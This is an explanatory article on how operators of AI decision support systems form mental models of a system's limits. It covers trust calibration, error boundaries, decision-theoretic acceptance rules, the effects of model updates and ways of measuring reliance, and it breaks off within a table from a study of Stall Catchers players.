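# What operators need to know about the limits of an AI system

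## What a mental model of an AI system is

The operator of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the person who acts on its output, supervises it or can override it. A doctor who reads a scan alongside a program's suggested diagnosis is an operator, and so is an officer who approves or rejects a target that software has proposed. Both work with a decision support system, software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person.

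"Mental model" is psychologists' term for an operator's working idea of what a system does, when it succeeds and when it fails. She uses it to predict the system's behaviour and decide what to do with each case. She needs one because she would gain little from the system if she rechecked every output, and would pass on all its mistakes if she rechecked nothing. Some operators build their mental model by trial and error. Others get onboarding, which teaches new users what a system can and cannot do before or during first use.

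A US National Academies committee concerned with military uses of AI concluded in *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* that people and AI systems together will outperform either alone only if the people can understand and predict what the system does. The committee also set other conditions, such as that people have enough control to act in time. It based all of these conditions on its own judgment, not on an experimental finding.

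### From Craik to Norman

The idea of a mental model predates AI. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people think by using a "small-scale model" of the outside world that they carry in their heads. An engineer can design a bridge in her mind and conclude that it will bear a train, without building test bridges and sending trains over them. In Craik's account, the thinker translates events into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into a prediction about events.

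Craik compared this to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that its output follows the water level at a port. A model has to share only the relations that matter for its purpose. Craik also recognized that a model must break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it stands for. This applies to an operator's model of an AI system too. A good one breaks down on cases that the operator will seldom meet or that do little harm.

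According to the Science Museum Group's *Craik, Kenneth James William 1914*, Craik spent part of the Second World War studying the "human factor" in military control panels and cockpits. The term "mental model" spread later, through the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's work in the early 1980s, according to the review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022).

*Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, describes the mental models that ordinary users have of machines. Norman watched people work with text editors, cameras and aircraft, and asked experienced calculator users to think aloud while they solved arithmetic problems. Their models were incomplete, and they could "run" them in their heads only to a limited extent. The models were also unstable, because people forgot details of a machine they had not used for a while. Users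 mixed up similar devices, kept habits that they themselves called superstitions, and preferred pressing extra buttons to thinking harder.

A poor mental model can still be usable, as the calculator's clear button shows. One type of calculator in the study needed two presses to clear all its registers, while two other types needed no clearing before a new problem. People pressed the button several times on every type. The habit did not reflect how the machines worked, but it took almost no effort, worked on all of them and spared the user from keeping count. Norman thought it a sensible simplification. But caution also led one woman to give up a feature that worked. She wrote her partial results on paper because she feared wiping the calculator's memory by accident.

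Operators of an AI system seldom have a precaution as easy as pressing "clear" again. The nearest equivalent is to check every output, and checking a diagnosis can take as long as making one.

Norman also distinguished four things that are easy to confuse. The system itself is *t*. Designers or teachers devise a conceptual model of it, *C(t)*, which should be accurate, consistent and complete. The user has her own mental model of it, *M(t)*. A researcher who studies her has only a model of that mental model, *C(M(t))*.

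This last gap affects any attempt to measure what operators believe. Researchers can capture only what they think to ask about, as *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points out. Their questions can also change the answers. Asking operators how trustworthy an AI system is, for example, may make them more sceptical of it. Observing behaviour avoids that problem, but workload, stress and fatigue affect what operators do without changing what they believe.

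### Knowing how it works and knowing when it is right

A mental model can include knowledge of how the system works (its mechanism) and of when it is right (its competence). Someone may know that her spam filter weighs the words in each message but not that it regularly discards emails from her bank. Her neighbour operates the filter better because he checks the junk folder whenever he expects an email from his bank, even though he has never heard of word weights.

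*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to trust machines, distinguishes three kinds of information about automation. Performance information describes what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process information describes how it operates. Purpose information describes why the designer built it and whether the present use falls within that intent. People infer one kind from another, for instance when they guess how a machine works from its record.

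A mental model can describe an AI system's competence without describing how the system works. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defined the simplest such model as a function *m: x → {T, F}*, which records whether the person trusts the system to be right on each input *x*. A person whose function matched the system's true record would know exactly when to accept its advice.

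Knowing how a system works still helps an operator in conditions where there is no record of its performance. A driver who knows that her car finds the lane with a camera can expect trouble in fog before she has ever driven it in fog. *Mental models*, a set of course notes from UC Irvine, draws a related distinction between functional models, which serve for everyday use, and structural models, which help when something breaks down and are hard to acquire from use alone.

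### Two kinds of boundary

The operational boundary of a system is the limit of the conditions and tasks in which it performs well enough for its use. The phrase covers two things. The operational design domain, a term from the engineering of automated cars, is the documented set of conditions in which the maker intends the system to work. The error boundary separates the inputs the system gets right from those it gets wrong, whether or not anyone has documented it.

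Suppose a car can keep itself in its lane, and its manual restricts this feature to motorways in dry weather. The car reaches a fork on a dry motorway where the painted line splits, follows the wrong branch and heads for the divider. The car is still within its design domain, but it has crossed its error boundary. The next day it steers without error along a well-painted country road, which the manual excludes from the design domain.

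Each line can mislead a driver who knows only that one. The manual contains no warning about the fork. After driving the country road, she may decide that the manual is overcautious and ignore it in heavy rain, where it is right.

An error boundary can also depend on features that the operator cannot see. Bansal and colleagues built a game in which an AI assistant labels box-like objects as defective or sound. A player sees an object's colour, shape and size, while the assistant also has data on the object's contents. A player can learn the rule if the assistant fails on all blue squares, but failures that depended on the contents would look random to her, and she could learn only how often they happen.

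### Trust, reliance and calibration

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Trust, as Lee and See define it, is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator's beliefs about a system shape her trust, and her trust shapes what she intends to do, but circumstances often prevent her from acting on that intention. She may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or doubt a recommendation but follow it because she has nine others waiting.

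Appropriate reliance is accepting output when it is likely enough to be right, and checking or overriding it when it is not. How likely it must be depends on how much harm errors do and how much effort checks take, and the threshold can be defined exactly using decision theory. Overreliance is accepting output that the operator should have rejected or checked, and underreliance is rejecting output that she should have accepted. Accepting one mistake does not prove overreliance, because even an operator who relies on the system appropriately will accept some errors.

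In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two failures misuse and disuse, and much of the literature still uses those terms. Lee and See illustrated misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. They illustrated disuse with paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

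False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley traced many of them to designers who ignore how rare the alarm's target is. If a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, a detector that catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of normal hours will give about ten false alarms for each true one. An operator who starts to ignore the detector is right that most of its alarms are false, but she will still miss the fault when it comes. Parasuraman and Riley used the term "abuse" for automating a task without regard for the effect on the people left running it. They held that such decisions by designers and managers can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's bad decision about whether to rely on a system may begin with them.

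Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's recommendations instead of looking for information oneself. It also applies when the system gives no warning, because an operator may take the lack of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists harms that range from false legal accusations to deaths.

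A better mental model would prevent only some of these failures. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) describes operators who misjudge how well they or the machine would do, operators who never notice that they can choose between working by hand and using the machine, and operators who knowingly pick the worse option. Teaching operators where a system fails addresses their misjudgement of the machine, but it may not help those who never consider working by hand.

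Calibration is how closely people's beliefs about a system's reliability, or the system's own confidence scores, match its actual reliability. Lee and See added two further measures, and an invented example shows why they are needed. An image recogniser gets 784 of 800 daylight pictures right (98%) but only 116 of 200 night pictures (58%), which makes it right 90% of the time overall.

An operator who estimates the system's accuracy at 90% for every picture is perfectly calibrated on average, but her estimate is wrong for both day and night pictures. Her trust lacks specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions or situations. Her colleague knows that the system does worse on night pictures but lowers his confidence only to 85% for them. His trust has poor resolution, because a large change in the system's capability produces only a small change in his trust.

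### Why learned systems are harder to model

Rule-based automation follows conditions that an engineer wrote. A low-altitude alarm, for example, may sound when an aircraft's height above sea level drops below a set figure. Anyone who has read that rule can work out that the alarm will stay silent when the aircraft flies low over a high mountain. Such machines do confuse people, as the calculators Norman studied did, but a confused user could look up a correct account of how they worked.

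Developers instead make a learned system by supplying examples, and a training procedure adjusts the system's numerical parameters until its outputs fit the examples well enough. Because nobody writes the resulting rule, it comes with no account of where it goes wrong. Developers can test the system on examples held back from training, but this yields only an error rate for those examples, perhaps broken down by categories that someone thought to label. A teacher therefore lacks the accurate and complete conceptual model, *C(t)* in Norman's notation, from which to start.

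The boundary between what a system can and cannot do may also be irregular. People generalise by similarity, and a colleague who handled one case well will probably handle another much like it. That inference is weaker for a learned system. An image classifier can recognise a photograph and then mislabel it after a change too slight for a person to notice, and a language model (a system that produces text by predicting likely continuations) can solve a problem and fail on the same problem reworded. Norman's users liked a single simple rule that covered every case, but such a rule will be wrong in many places if the boundary is irregular.

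The output also gives little warning that it may be wrong. People who are asked about something they don't understand tend to hesitate or become vague, and listeners use those cues, but a language model can present an invented reference in the same confident prose as a real one. Some systems attach a confidence score to each answer, which helps to the extent that the score is well calibrated.

An update can make an operator's mental model wrong even when it makes the system more accurate overall. Bansal and colleagues imagined a doctor who uses an AI system that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital after discharge. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients, so her mental model now leads her to trust wrong predictions.

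They tested the effect in their game. Online workers played 150 rounds with an assistant that was right 80% of the time. In each round, a player could accept the assistant's label, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no gain. Accepting every label earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so knowing the assistant's overall accuracy was worth no money, and players profited only by learning where it failed.

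At round 75 the researchers raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%. Scores improved when the new version made only errors that the old one had also made. When it failed on objects that the old version had labelled correctly, players had to relearn when it was likely to fail, and they did worse than players who had kept the less accurate assistant. The experiment shows that a person and an AI system can perform worse together after the system becomes more accurate, although a game about boxes cannot show how large the effect would be in a hospital.

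Ordinary retraining easily produces the harmful kind of update. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on records of reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Predictive performance rose every time, but the second version got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the first had got right. A 25-fold increase in training data is probably larger than most updates to a system in service, so the lower figures may overstate the problem for routine updates.

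As a remedy, the researchers also tried adding a penalty during training for errors that the old version did not make. A moderate penalty preserved more of the old version's correct answers with little loss in performance, but a heavy one could reduce performance considerably. The researchers said that developers at the time optimised almost exclusively for performance.

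## What an operator needs to know to rely on a system rationally

An operator who receives a recommendation can accept it, override it with her own answer, or check it before she decides. In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, the rational choice is the option she estimates will have the lowest average loss. She therefore needs to know enough about the system to estimate the loss from each option.

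### The acceptance rule

Let *p* be the chance that the system is right in the case at hand, and *q* the chance that the operator's own answer is right. A wrong answer costs *A* if she reached it by accepting and *B* if she reached it by overriding. A check costs *k* in time or effort, and for simplicity it always reveals the right answer. The average costs are:

- accept: (1 − *p*) × *A*
- override: (1 − *q*) × *B*
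- check: *k*

Suppose the image recogniser from the previous section labels vehicles as military or civilian. 80% of its pictures are taken in daylight and the rest at night. It labels 98% of the daylight pictures and 58% of the night pictures correctly, or 90% overall. An operator working alone labels 80% correctly, day or night.

If she knows only the overall figure, her best policy is to accept every label, because the recogniser's 90% accuracy is higher than her 80%. She then gets 900 of 1,000 pictures right. If she also knows that the recogniser does worse on night pictures, she can accept the 800 daylight labels (784 right) and use her own judgement on the 200 night pictures (160 right). She then gets 944 right, or 94.4%, although neither she nor the recogniser has become any better at labelling.

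Now add costs. If any error costs 100 and a check costs 10, the averages per picture are as follows.

| | Accept | Override | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight picture | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Night picture | 42 | 20 | 10 |

She should accept by day and check by night. If a check cost 30 instead, she should override by night.

The operator doesn't need an exact estimate of the recogniser's accuracy to apply the rule. When checking isn't worthwhile, she can believe it is right on 50% or 70% of night pictures and make the same decision, because both figures are below her own 80%. If she believed it was right on 85%, she would accept its labels and make many more mistakes. She also needs a fair idea of her own ability. An operator who thinks she labels 99% of pictures correctly will keep overriding the recogniser and get only 80% right.

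Accepting a wrong answer and overriding a right one often do unequal amounts of harm, *A* and *B*. On a yes-or-no question, overriding is a mistake exactly when the system is right, which has probability *p*, so the average harm from overriding is *p* × *B*. Accepting does less harm on average when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *B*). In the box-labelling game that Bansal and colleagues built, the payoffs make this threshold 16 / (16 + 4), or 80%. If attacking a civilian vehicle is 99 times as bad as letting a military one pass, an operator should not act on the label "military" unless it is more than 99% likely to be right, so the recogniser's 98% by day would no longer be enough.

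### When there is time for only a few checks

Suppose 20 recommendations arrive together and the operator can check two. On average, 16 are for daylight pictures and contain 0.32 errors, and four are for night pictures and contain 1.68. She catches 0.2 errors on average (2 × 0.10) if she picks the two at random, and 0.84 (2 × 0.42) if both are for night pictures. She would have to check eight or nine at random to catch as many.

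This works only because she can recognise a night picture at a glance. If the recogniser instead failed whenever the lens was slightly out of focus, and she could tell only by checking the picture, knowing about the failure would not help her choose which pictures to check. Her two well-chosen checks still leave 1.16 expected errors among the 20. If she has time to judge the other two night pictures herself, that number falls to 0.72.

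An operator also needs to know what an error rate is measured over. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes an inspection system that is right on 95% of images. Inspecting one large item can take 30 images. If the errors are independent and one wrong image spoils the verdict, the chance of a wrong verdict is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. A factory manager who took "95% accurate" to mean 95% of items would greatly overestimate the system's reliability, even though the figure she was given was correct.

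### Rare targets

In the earlier fault detector example, most alarms were false because faults were rare. The acceptance rule determines how an operator should respond to such alarms. Suppose 1% of contacts (objects that a sensor picks up, such as unidentified aircraft) are hostile, and a warning system flags 99% of hostile contacts and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 contacts, it flags 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of its 594 alarms, or one in six, are true.

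The system still classifies 95% of all contacts correctly. An operator who used that figure as *p* would believe almost every alarm. The right value of *p* is about 17% when the system raises an alarm and 99.99% when it doesn't. If she cannot check an alarm, she should act on it only if ignoring a real threat would do more than five times as much harm as acting against a harmless contact.

Where 20% of contacts are hostile, five out of six alarms from the same system, with the same error rates, are true. So *p* depends partly on the share of contacts that are hostile where the system is used, which the maker cannot print in a manual.

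### A list of what must be known

Each item below either helps the operator estimate a term in the rule or warns her that an old estimate no longer holds.

- What task the system performs, and from which inputs. The recogniser labels vehicles, and a correct label does not settle whether anyone should attack one. Knowing the inputs also tells the operator when she has information that the system lacks. A doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking his medicine, for example, when the electronic record does not show it.

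- What the system does not check. Stadelmann and colleagues imagine software that flags sharp departures from normal activity. A slow shift in movement patterns would never trigger it, though it might worry an experienced analyst.

- How old its data are. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before they put it into service, so it does not learn from what happens afterwards. In another of the paper's hypothetical cases, a system gives a site high priority as a target because it resembles sites of hostile activity in past conflicts. Since the developers collected the training data, civilians have begun to use such sites for logistics. Current inputs can be out of date too, as when a picture is three days old.

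- How often it errs in each condition. The conditions should be ones that the operator can recognise, and the figures should count the thing she decides about. Test results carry over only as far as her cases resemble the test cases.

- Which way it errs. A recogniser that mislabels civilian vehicles as military and one that does the opposite can have the same accuracy, but the costs *A* and *B* may differ enormously.

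- What its confidence score means. If the score is well calibrated in her conditions, nine out of ten labels with a score of 90% will be right, and she can use the score as *p*. If it only ranks outputs from more to less likely, 90% is not a probability at all.

- What it does past its limits. It may refuse to answer, give a warning, or produce an answer that looks like any other. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate the danger with a curve fitted to 11 points from a simple parabola. The curve follows the parabola closely where the points are dense and strays from it across a wide gap, but it gives a value everywhere, with nothing to mark the bad stretch.

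- What an update changed. Suppose a new version of the recogniser is right on 93% of daylight pictures and 88% of night pictures, which raises its overall accuracy from 90% to 92%. An operator who keeps her old habit of overriding at night falls from 94.4% to 90.4%. If she learns the new pattern and accepts everything, she gets 92%, which is still worse than before the update.

The maker can supply most of this information, but not *q*, which is how often the operator's own answers are right. To learn *q*, she has to answer some questions without the system's help and find out later how many she got right.

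### A formal model of the error boundary

The list will be easy or hard to use depending on the shape of the system's errors. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a companion to their paper on updates, describe that shape formally. A system *h* receives an input *x* and recommends *h*(*x*). Its error boundary is a function *f* that gives "true" where the recommendation is correct and "false" where it is not:

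*f*: (*x*, *h*(*x*)) → {T, F}

The operator's mental model is the trust map *m* from the previous section, now written *m*: *x′* → {T, F}, where *x′* contains only the features she can see. The map cannot match *f* if the errors depend on anything else.

A two-valued map is a simplification, and Bansal and colleagues note that a fuller one could give a probability and take the system's confidence into account. The simple version also leaves out how bad each kind of error is. In the example, the best map is to trust the recogniser by day but not at night, provided all errors are equally bad. If attacking a civilian vehicle is 99 times as bad as missing a military one, it is no longer right to trust the recogniser by day either, although the recogniser has not changed.

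Bansal and colleagues single out two properties of an error boundary. The first is parsimony, or how simple the boundary is to state. A system that fails on older patients with high blood pressure has a fairly parsimonious boundary, because an operator has to remember only one combination of two conditions. If it also fails on younger patients with low blood pressure, the operator has to remember two combinations. The second property is stochasticity, or randomness. A boundary is not stochastic if a description such as "young patients with low blood pressure" covers all the errors and no correct answers. If the system gets 10% of those patients right, the boundary is somewhat stochastic.

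The recogniser's boundary is very parsimonious, since the single word "night" describes it. It is also random on both sides, because the recogniser errs on 42% of night pictures and 2% of daylight ones. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons for such randomness. Training may sacrifice some unusual cases to keep the model simple, the operator may be unable to see a feature that separates two cases, or the outcome may be partly unpredictable from any data the system has.

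An operator's mental model of a system's error boundary can be too broad (over-generalised) or too narrow (over-fitted). If she distrusts every dim picture, she will override good labels on pictures from cloudy afternoons. If she distrusts only pictures from rainy nights, because the first error she saw came from one, she will accept bad labels on pictures from dry nights. In their game, Bansal and colleagues found that people learned simple and regular boundaries more easily.

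The pattern of a system's errors can matter more than their number. A rival recogniser might be right on every daylight picture but only 45% of night pictures. It is less accurate overall (89%), but an operator who overrides it at night raises their combined accuracy to 96%. Another rival might be right on 90% of pictures in every condition. Its operator can do no better than accept every answer and get 90%, because its errors follow no pattern she could learn. Bansal and colleagues advise developers to weigh a small loss of accuracy against the human errors that a more regular error boundary would prevent.

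### Workarounds and confusions

The acceptance rule allows three responses, but experienced operators often have more. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* summarises a field study of eight panel operators, who monitor and control petrochemical plants. Joseph Borders, Gary Klein and Ron Besuijen started with the usual definition of a mental model, an understanding of how something works. Their findings led them to expand it to four parts: how the system works, how it fails, workarounds, and confusions.

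A workaround can lower the operator's average cost. If the operator of the recogniser can order a second picture under floodlights at a cost of 5, and the recogniser does as well on it as on a daylight picture, her average cost is 5 + 2 = 7, compared with 10 for a check. She could not have learned of this option from a list of error rates alone.

Confusions cover a different risk, which is misreading the system. An operator may know that the recogniser struggles at night but still mistake a three-day-old picture for a live one because the screen shows both in the same frame. She would then apply a correct rule to a picture it doesn't fit.

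The matrix is based on eight operators in one industry, which is a small basis for a general theory, and the plants they operate are not learned systems. It describes what these operators knew but doesn't show that each part of that knowledge improves decisions. It is most useful as a reminder of what a table of error rates leaves out.

### Measuring whether reliance was rational

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes the conventional way to check whether operators follow the acceptance rule, which is to look at the outcome of each case. Accepting a wrong recommendation counts as overreliance, and rejecting a correct one counts as underreliance.

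By that method, even an operator who decides as well as anyone could with her information will appear to be at fault. If she accepts the recogniser's labels by day and uses her own judgement at night, she will still accept 16 wrong labels in 800 daylight pictures and, assuming that her errors are unrelated to the recogniser's, reject about 23 correct ones at night.

A more refined measure, Appropriateness of Reliance, compares the person's answers before and after she sees the advice. One component is the share of cases in which she starts out wrong and switches to a correct recommendation. This excludes answers she would have got right anyway, but it is still based on outcomes.

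*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that judging reliance by outcomes leads researchers to contradictory conclusions. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet most of their individual mistakes come from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that they rely on it too much.

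Their alternative begins with cases where the person and the system disagree, because agreement doesn't show whether she relied on the system. The reliance level is the share of those cases in which she goes with the system. They compare her results with two figures. The baseline is the score from always following either the person or the system, whichever is better overall, which is 90% in the example. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and the case itself and always picks the answer more likely to be right, which is 94.4%. The partnership can therefore add at most 4.4 points.

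Guo and colleagues then divide a person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, they calculate the best score anyone could achieve while following the system as often as that person does. Reliance loss is the benchmark minus this score, and discrimination loss is this score minus the person's actual score. They then divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline.

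If their errors are unrelated, the operator and the recogniser disagree on about 260 of 1,000 pictures, 170 by day and 90 at night. Under the best policy, the operator follows the recogniser on the 170 daytime disagreements, which is a reliance level of 65%. The table compares that policy with two worse ones.

| Operator's policy | Reliance level | Right overall | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
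|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the recogniser by day only | 65% | 94.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows it | 100% | 90.0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Follows it in a random 65% of disagreements | 65% | 86.5% | 0 | 1.8 |

The operator in the last row defers to the recogniser exactly as often as she should, but does worse than if she had accepted everything, because she does not know when to trust it. Telling her to trust it more or less would not address this.

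Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with AI help. The participants did better than either they or the AI would have done alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. They followed the AI somewhat too often, but this accounted for little of the shortfall. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

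In Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, by contrast, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by overriding it. Knowing a system's error boundary is little help to an operator who can't do better than the system in the cases where it tends to fail.

The discrimination losses may be overstated. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues calculated the ideal decision-maker's choices from the same data they used to score those choices. Where every case is unique, this amounts to letting the decision-maker see the answers, which exaggerates how well anyone could do. They report that a coarser estimate, which groups similar cases, supported the same conclusions.

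### If the boundary has no short description

The discussion so far assumes that someone can say where a system fails, as with the recogniser, which fails at night. But a real learned system may fail on scattered cases with nothing obvious in common. Stadelmann and colleagues maintain that any single output of such a system may be wrong, and that it is technically difficult to predict which outputs will be.

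In one example, a language model received a riddle that stated outright that the surgeon was the boy's father, but the model answered that the surgeon was his mother. That is the answer to a well-known riddle with nearly the same wording, which presumably appeared many times in the model's training data. A manual would be very unlikely to warn of this particular failure.

An incomplete description can still be useful. If the operator recognises only half of the night pictures and overrides the recogniser on those, she gets 92.2% right, which achieves half of the possible improvement. She can also benefit even if she overrides some daylight pictures by mistake. On average, overriding a night picture gains 0.22 correct answers (0.80 − 0.58) and overriding a daylight picture loses 0.18 (0.98 − 0.80), so her overrides improve accuracy as long as more than 45% of them are on night pictures.

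Another reply, from Stadelmann and colleagues, is to teach operators how machine learning works. Someone who understands that a model reproduces likely patterns from its training data will expect trouble with unfamiliar inputs and with cases that look familiar but differ in an important detail. They claim that this understanding ensures realistic expectations, but they support the claim only with hypothetical examples. An operator could fully understand the surgeon error after seeing it and still fail to predict the next error.

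The operator does not have to remember the whole description either. *Beyond Accuracy* mentions software that uses decision trees (branching sequences of simple questions) to predict where a model will fail, and suggests giving users a scratchpad that records the errors found so far. The paper says that such tools need more testing in actual decision-making.

If errors are scattered evenly, the objection succeeds. The operator has only one overall error rate to go on, so under the rule she should treat every case alike. At 90% accuracy, if each error is a loss of 100 and each check a loss of 10, accepting everything and checking everything have the same expected loss. If she has time to check only a few cases, she might as well choose them at random. If errors are too serious to tolerate at that rate, it makes sense not to use the system for that task.

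### Forecasts of an enemy's behaviour

A different objection is that for some outputs no useful value of *p* exists. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, accepts reliability as a standard for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because somebody can in principle check whether the label was right. He thinks the standard fails for software that proposes plans or predicts what an enemy intends. Nobody can verify such output in advance, and people may disagree about it even afterwards, since a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a coincidence in the data.

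Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. More data can bring people closer to the answer to a puzzle, but it cannot settle a mystery, which has no objectively correct solution. Pfaff considers enemy intent a mystery.

He proposes instead to judge the "fit" of the whole arrangement of staff, software and procedures. The arrangement fits its surroundings if it presents the relevant information clearly, produces plausible explanations suited to the context, and leads to timely decisions that people revise as results come in. Commanders would reassess fit in each round of decisions and watch for signs that their understanding was diverging from events.

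Pfaff also worries that reliability can be dangerous. He cites the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that people pay less attention to a system that seldom fails. The operator's own skill, *q* in the acceptance rule, declines from lack of practice, and she stops noticing which pictures were taken at night. This is a reason to keep measuring the operator as well as the system, for both puzzles and mysteries.

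Fit is less of an alternative to reliability than Pfaff suggests. He argues from theory and does not say how to measure fit or how much of it a commander needs before acting. He compares the commander to a predator that needs to catch only enough of its prey to survive, but the share of prey it catches is also a success rate. A staff that reviews its forecasts after each round builds a record of how often they were right. Many forecasts also include claims that can be checked later, such as whether a column crosses a river before dawn, even if its commander's reasons remain unclear.

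Much of the objection still holds. Comparable cases may be few, and an enemy can change his behaviour because he has worked out what the software predicts. A 90% success rate against last year's tactics may then be a poor guide to its accuracy now. An operator who has to act on such a forecast still weighs the chance that it is wrong, but without a dependable error rate. The items on the list that do not depend on a success rate therefore become more important, such as which data the forecast used, how old they were and what the forecast left out.

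Many military systems will produce both kinds of output. One screen may show a count of vehicles, for which testers can measure an error rate, next to an assessment of why the vehicles are there. The operator needs to know which is which, because a good record of counting vehicles is no evidence that the assessment is right.

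## What people learn about a system's limits by using it

An operator who has no list of a system's weaknesses has to work them out from the cases she sees. Researchers have studied how well people do this with games, trivia questions, medical videos and translated speech. The researchers' findings depend a good deal on how they measured what people had learned.

### Asking, predicting and watching

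Researchers can ask operators whether they understand a system, ask them to predict when it will be right, or watch which of its outputs they accept, but there is no standard method. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies that tried to elicit people's mental models, describes the concept as fragmented and the methods as diverse.

Asking people what they have learned about a system's limits is quick, but they can be confident and wrong, or can act on a pattern they couldn't put into words. Their predictions of how the system will perform are easier to score. If the operator of the image recogniser must predict whether it will label a night picture correctly before she sees the label, her answer depends on what she believes about the recogniser, not on whether she can identify the vehicle herself. But asking her to predict can change what she believes, as any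 question can. Watching which labels she accepts records the behaviour that does good or harm, but she may accept a label only because she recognised the vehicle herself.

### The trouble with acceptance rates

The simplest measure is how often an operator accepts the system's output. Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two operators respond as follows.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
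|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 14 of 20 (70%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 68% |
| *d*′ | 1.1 | 1.7 |

B is much better than A at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but someone who saw only their acceptance rates, and knew that the system was right 80% of the time, might conclude that A trusts it a little too much and B a little too little. A third operator who accepted 68 outputs at random would have the same acceptance rate as B, but would accept about 54 right ones and 14 wrong ones.

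The measure *d*′ ("d prime") comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from her willingness to say yes. The theory assumes that each output gives the operator an impression of how sound it is, and that she accepts every output whose impression is above some threshold. Impressions of right outputs follow one bell curve and impressions of wrong outputs follow another, lower one. *d*′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

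*d*′ = *z*(share of right outputs accepted) − *z*(share of wrong outputs accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. For A, *d*′ is 1.64 − 0.52, or about 1.1. For B, it is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7. For the operator who accepts at random, it is 0.

If A became as strict as B but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, she would accept about 57 right outputs and 6 wrong ones, which is fewer right outputs and more wrong ones than B accepts.

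A higher *d*′ does not always mean better results. A makes 82 correct decisions (76 right outputs accepted and 6 wrong ones rejected) and B makes 80. But in Bansal and colleagues' box-labelling game, which pays 4 cents for accepting a right label and deducts 16 for accepting a wrong one, A would earn 80 cents and B would earn $1.92. Which operator is better depends on how serious an error is.

### Good decisions without knowing the assistant

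Knowing the subject also raises an operator's *d*′, even if she knows nothing about the system. This matters in one of the few experiments with practised users. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and marking each vessel as flowing or stalled.

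The players judged 60 videos alone and then 80 with a simulated assistant that was right 75% of the time. The researchers showed them the correct answer after each of the first 40 assisted videos but not after the last 40. One group's assistant erred equally on both kinds of vessel. Another group's assistant missed nine of the 20 stalled vessels in each set of 40 videos but raised only one false alarm. The third group's assistant missed one stalled vessel and raised nine false alarms.

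Afterwards, 72% of players disagreed or were unsure when the researchers asked if they knew what types of errors the assistant made. The researchers also asked which kind of vessel it got wrong more often. Of the 19 players who answered in the group whose assistant erred equally on both kinds, 12 (63%) said "equally". Of the 33 whose assistant erred more on one kind, 21 (64%) also said "equally", and only nine picked the right kind. Because these shares are almost identical, the correct answers in the first group probably had little to do with anything the players had noticed.

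The players' behaviour looks better than their answers. The table groups players by how well they did alone. Its last three columns come from the 40 assisted videos without feedback, with *d*′ calculated from the group averages.

| Skill | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with assistant | Agreed overall | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 51% | 67% | 74% | 77% | 64% | 0.4 |
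| Middle | 68% | 74% | 67% | 77% | 40% | 1.0 |
| High | 88% | 88% | 73% | 91% | 20% | 2.2 |

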